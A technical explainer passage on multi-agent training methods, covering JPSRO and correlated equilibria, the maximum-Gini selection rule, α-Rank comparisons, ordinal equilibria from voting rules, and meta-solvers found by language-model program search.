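Luke Marris and colleagues designed Joint PSRO (JPSRO) to train towards correlated equilibria instead. Let σ(a) be the probability that a mediator draws profile a. For a correlated equilibrium, every player k, every policy aᵏ that the mediator might recommend, and every alternative b must satisfy

Σ σ(aᵏ, a⁻ᵏ) (Mᵏ(b, a⁻ᵏ) − Mᵏ(aᵏ, a⁻ᵏ)) ≤ 0

where the sum is over the other players' policies a⁻ᵏ. The payoffs are fixed numbers, so each condition is linear in the unknown probabilities σ.

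At the junction, let c be the probability that both drivers go and w the probability that both wait. Let g₁ and g₂ be the probabilities that only driver 1 or only driver 2 goes. The conditions for driver 1 are

g₁ ≥ 10c (when told to go, waiting is no better)

w ≤ 10g₂ (when told to wait, going is no better)

and driver 2's are the same with g₁ and g₂ exchanged. A fair coin toss over who goes satisfies all four.

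Each linear condition cuts the space of distributions along a flat surface, so the correlated equilibria form a convex shape with flat sides. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is therefore another one. Nash equilibria don't have this property, because the drivers must also choose independently, which requires the nonlinear equation c = (c + g₁)(c + g₂) to hold.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear the recommendation. No player may gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always using one policy b:

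Σ σ(a) (Mᵏ(b, a⁻ᵏ) − Mᵏ(a)) ≤ 0

where the sum is now over all profiles. Suppose a mediator in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors always tells both players to make the same choice, picked at random. Each earns 0 by obeying. Someone who always plays Paper also averages 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who has just heard "Rock" knows that the opponent heard it too, and would win by playing Paper. It is therefore not a correlated equilibrium.

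Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, which has to meet fewer conditions. With three players and ten policies each, a correlated equilibrium must meet 270 conditions and a coarse one 30.

### Picking one equilibrium

Games usually have infinitely many correlated equilibria, so JPSRO needs a rule for choosing one. It can use a linear program to find one that maximises the total payoff, but several equilibria may tie for the maximum. At the junction, for example, the total payoff is the same whatever the coin's bias.

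Marris and colleagues propose choosing the equilibrium with the highest Gini impurity, 1 − Σ σ(a)². This is the probability that two independent draws from the mediator give different profiles, so it is highest when the weight is spread evenly. Exactly one equilibrium has the highest score, because if two different equilibria tied, an equal mixture of them would also be an equilibrium and would score higher. Finding it is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve.

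At the junction, giving the four outcomes equal weight would make the chance of a crash 25%, and a driver told to go would rather wait. The maximum-Gini equilibrium lowers that chance to 3.3%, just enough that the driver is willing to go. Each driver goes alone 32.7% of the time, and both wait 31.3% of the time. A driver told to go is then indifferent between going and waiting, so going earns 0 on average, and the mediator does no better than if everyone always waited.

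The table gives the average payoff per driver at the junction and in the earlier version of Chicken.

| Distribution | Junction | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 0 | 4.67 |
| α-Rank, infinite α | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Maximum-Gini correlated equilibrium | 0 | 4.24 |
| Correlated equilibrium with highest total payoff | 0.5 | 5.25 |

α-Rank pays more than the maximum-Gini rule in both games. It gives half the weight to each driver going alone, so it never includes a crash.

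Marris and colleagues designed the Gini rule to spread the weight so that new policies have to cope with many opponents, rather than to get a high payoff. They also suggest replacing the 0 in the conditions with a number ε to trade spread for payoff. A positive ε allows small gains from disobeying, and a negative one requires that players lose by disobeying. Using the lowest possible ε at the junction gives the fair coin toss.

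Unlike α-Rank at infinite α, the Gini rule depends on the sizes of gains and losses. It gives a crash 14.7% of the weight in Chicken, where the stakes are lower, but 3.3% at the junction. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the rule's result, though the multiplication can change which equilibrium has the highest total payoff.

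### Training against a joint distribution

JPSRO follows the same loop as PSRO, but it draws the other players' policies together instead of independently, which matters with three or more players. Suppose players 2 and 3 always go to the same concert, chosen by a coin toss. If a program drew their choices separately, they would disagree half the time, and player 1 would train for situations that never occur. Marris and colleagues note that earlier work with α-Rank had split its weights into a separate distribution for each player, which discards the correlation between players' choices.

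The oracle has two versions. For coarse correlated equilibria, it finds one best response per player to the distribution of the others' policies. For correlated equilibria, it finds a separate best response to each recommendation a player might receive. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example with matching choices, the coarse version finds no gain, but the correlated version finds that a player recommended Rock does better by playing Paper.

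Adding a response to every recommendation can double a player's policies in each round, so a player who starts with one could have 1,024 after ten rounds. In the experiments, the program added for each player only the response with the largest gain.

Both versions eventually reach an equilibrium of the full game, for any number of players and any mix of interests. If the meta-solver has found an equilibrium of the table but some player could still gain by deviating, that player's best response must be a new policy, because at an equilibrium no policy already in the table offers a gain. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must eventually stop, and when it does, no player can gain by deviating.

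This argument uses ordinary best responses, so JPSRO needs neither PBR nor a novelty requirement. In the five-strategy game where α-Rank with best responses missed X, JPSRO would find X for the same reason that double oracle does.

However, the guarantee covers only convergence to some equilibrium, which may not be the one the selection rule would choose in the full game. If the two firms choosing a technology both start with Y, JPSRO stops immediately, as α-PSRO does, even though both firms would earn more with X. Convergence can also take exponentially many rounds.

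### α-Rank inside JPSRO

Marris and colleagues compared several meta-solvers in three games, with exact best responses and a limit of six hours per run. One was α-Rank, which they ran with its joint weights and with ordinary best responses instead of PBR.

They measured the remaining incentive to deviate with an equilibrium gap. For the coarse version, this is

Σₖ max(0, the most that player k could gain by ignoring the mediator)

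A loss from deviating counts as 0, so the gap is 0 in the three-player matching game, where applying NashConv to α-Rank's weights gave −1/2.

They calculated the gap and the payoffs twice, first under each meta-solver's own weights and then under the table's equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Like Wang and Wellman's measure, the second calculation evaluates the policies separately from the meta-solver's weights.

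| Game | Players' interests | Correlated-equilibrium methods | α-Rank | PRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 3 players | Opposed | Several reached a gap of essentially zero | Found policies that support an equilibrium, but ran out of time | Found policies that support an equilibrium |
| Trade Comm, 2 players | Identical | Nearly all reached the highest total payoff | Did well | Made no progress |
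| Sheriff, 2 players | Mixed | Some reached the highest total payoff | Reached the highest total payoff | Reached the highest total payoff |

In Trade Comm, each player privately receives one of three items, sends the other a message and then proposes a trade. Both earn 1 if the proposals are compatible and 0 otherwise. To succeed, they have to agree on what the messages mean, and training can easily settle on a code that works for only some of the items.

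Marris and colleagues didn't expect α-Rank to succeed in this game, since the other older meta-solvers failed, and they don't explain why it did. When both players receive the same payoff, every arrow in the response graph leads to a pair of policies that is better for both. α-Rank therefore puts no weight on a pair that either player could improve by switching to another policy in the table. This may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because PRD also tends to move towards better pairs.

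Sheriff is a negotiation between a smuggler and an official, who can accept a bribe or search for contraband. If the search finds nothing, the official must compensate the smuggler.

| Best equilibrium in Sheriff | Smuggler | Sheriff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Coarse correlated | 13.64 | 2.00 | 15.64 |

The coarse version allows a far higher total, but only if both players commit to following the mediator's recommendation before hearing it. Training with α-Rank produced policies that achieve the best total under each definition.

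The correlated-equilibrium methods did not all do better in Sheriff. One method, which picked at random among the equilibria with the highest total payoff in each round's table, settled on a worse outcome. The coarse correlated-equilibrium method with the lowest possible ε didn't reach the highest total payoff in the iterations available.

α-Rank did better in these experiments than you might expect, given that JPSRO's guarantee doesn't cover it, and its clearest weakness was speed. But three small games are too few to show when α-Rank will find good policies, and the experiments didn't test it with PBR.

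### The methods side by side

| | PRD | JPSRO | α-PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training converges to | No general guarantee | A correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium | A sink of the response graph, with the novelty-bound oracle |
| Oracle | Best response | Best response to joint play | PBR |
| Do payoff sizes matter? | Yes | Yes | Only for dividing weight between sinks |
| Is a mediator needed to play the result? | No | Yes | Yes, to reproduce the joint weights |
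| Cost of solving the table | An unknown number of simulation steps | Polynomial in the number of profiles for the Gini rule | Polynomial in the number of profiles |
| Choice among several solutions | Depends on the start and on errors | The user chooses a rule | Depends on the type of noise |

All three need payoffs for every profile, so none avoids the exponential growth of the table. The Gini rule can make solving easier if the equilibrium gives every profile some weight, because the program can then use one unknown per condition instead of one per profile. With three players and 51 policies each, that is 153 unknowns for a coarse correlated equilibrium or 7,650 for a correlated one, instead of 132,651.

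The shortcut fails for correlated equilibria if one policy is always worse than another, because the worse policy must get zero weight. PSRO often produces such policies as training improves on earlier ones, so the program should remove them first.

### Equilibria from preferences alone

α-Rank at infinite α needs to know only which payoff is higher. Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026), in *Nash without Numbers*, define a Nash equilibrium that also works without payoff sizes. Each player only has to rank their own strategies for every combination of the others' choices.

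A best response to opponents who randomise is difficult to define when there are no payoffs to average. Gemp and colleagues define it by a vote. Each ballot is the player's ranking of replies to one combination of the opponents' choices, weighted by the probability of that combination. The winning reply is the best response. An equilibrium is a set of independent mixed strategies in which each player uses only winning replies.

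In biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, the ballots are as follows.

| Opponent plays | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | Rock | Scissors |
| Paper | Scissors | Paper | Rock |
| Scissors | Rock | Scissors | Paper |

The Borda rule gives 2 points to a first choice, 1 to a second and 0 to a third. If the opponent plays all three strategies equally often, each reply averages 1 point, so they tie. The equilibrium is therefore 1/3 for each strategy, which matches the α-Rank scores at infinite α rather than the usual Nash equilibrium. PBR similarly adds up the weight of the profiles in which a switch is an improvement.

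Gemp and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for several families of voting rules, including Borda. But their approach still has two problems that α-Rank was meant to avoid. First, they conclude that their equilibria can't in general be computed in polynomial time, because Borda can turn a zero-sum game into one that isn't. Second, a game can still have several equilibria. The concert game has three, although in the mixed one each player now chooses each concert half the time.

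If players' payoffs have sizes as well as rankings, ignoring the sizes weakens what fictitious play can guarantee. Suppose that, in a two-player game, the payoffs of a player's own strategies are non-negative and add up to 1, whatever the opponent does. Fictitious play that uses only the rankings can then guarantee that, in the long run, neither player could gain more than 3/4 by deviating. With full payoffs, the bound is 1/2.

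The experiments didn't use these equilibria to train new agents. One experiment ranked existing Atari programs against a worst-case choice of games. Another used data from 115 four-person elections and found that in about 70% of them, at least one voter could have done better by voting differently.

### Meta-solvers found by program search

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* takes a more empirical approach, using a system called AlphaEvolve to search for meta-solvers with a language model. The researchers scored each candidate by how little players could gain by deviating after PSRO had run on four small games.

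The search produced a complicated solver called SHOR-PSRO. It combines regret matching, which favours policies that would have done well so far, with a pull towards the best single policy and a schedule that changes the solver's settings during training. The researchers removed one part at a time and tested each version on 14 other games. Removing regret matching typically made the remaining incentive to deviate about 18 times as large. Removing the pull or the schedule slightly improved the results.

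Their simplified solver, PM-PSRO, repeats these steps for each player:

1. Calculate what each policy earns against the other players' current mixtures.
2. Subtract the plain average of these payoffs, and add the result to a running total for each policy.
3. Weight the policies in proportion to their totals, giving zero to any with a negative total.

The final answer is the average of the weights over all repetitions. The program does 1,000 repetitions at first and 20 more for each policy added. On the held-out games, PM-PSRO typically left about 13% less incentive to deviate than SHOR-PSRO.

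PM-PSRO gives each player a separate mixture, so it can't represent the coin toss at the junction. The published code updates the players in turn, starting from equal weights. Driver 1 updates first and waits, because going has an expected payoff of −4.5 and waiting has a payoff of 0. Since driver 1 is waiting, driver 2 goes. Neither has a reason to change, so the order of the players in the code decides who gets to go.

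The researchers give no proof that either solver converges, and they leave cooperative general-sum games to future work. Both solvers come from a single run of the search.
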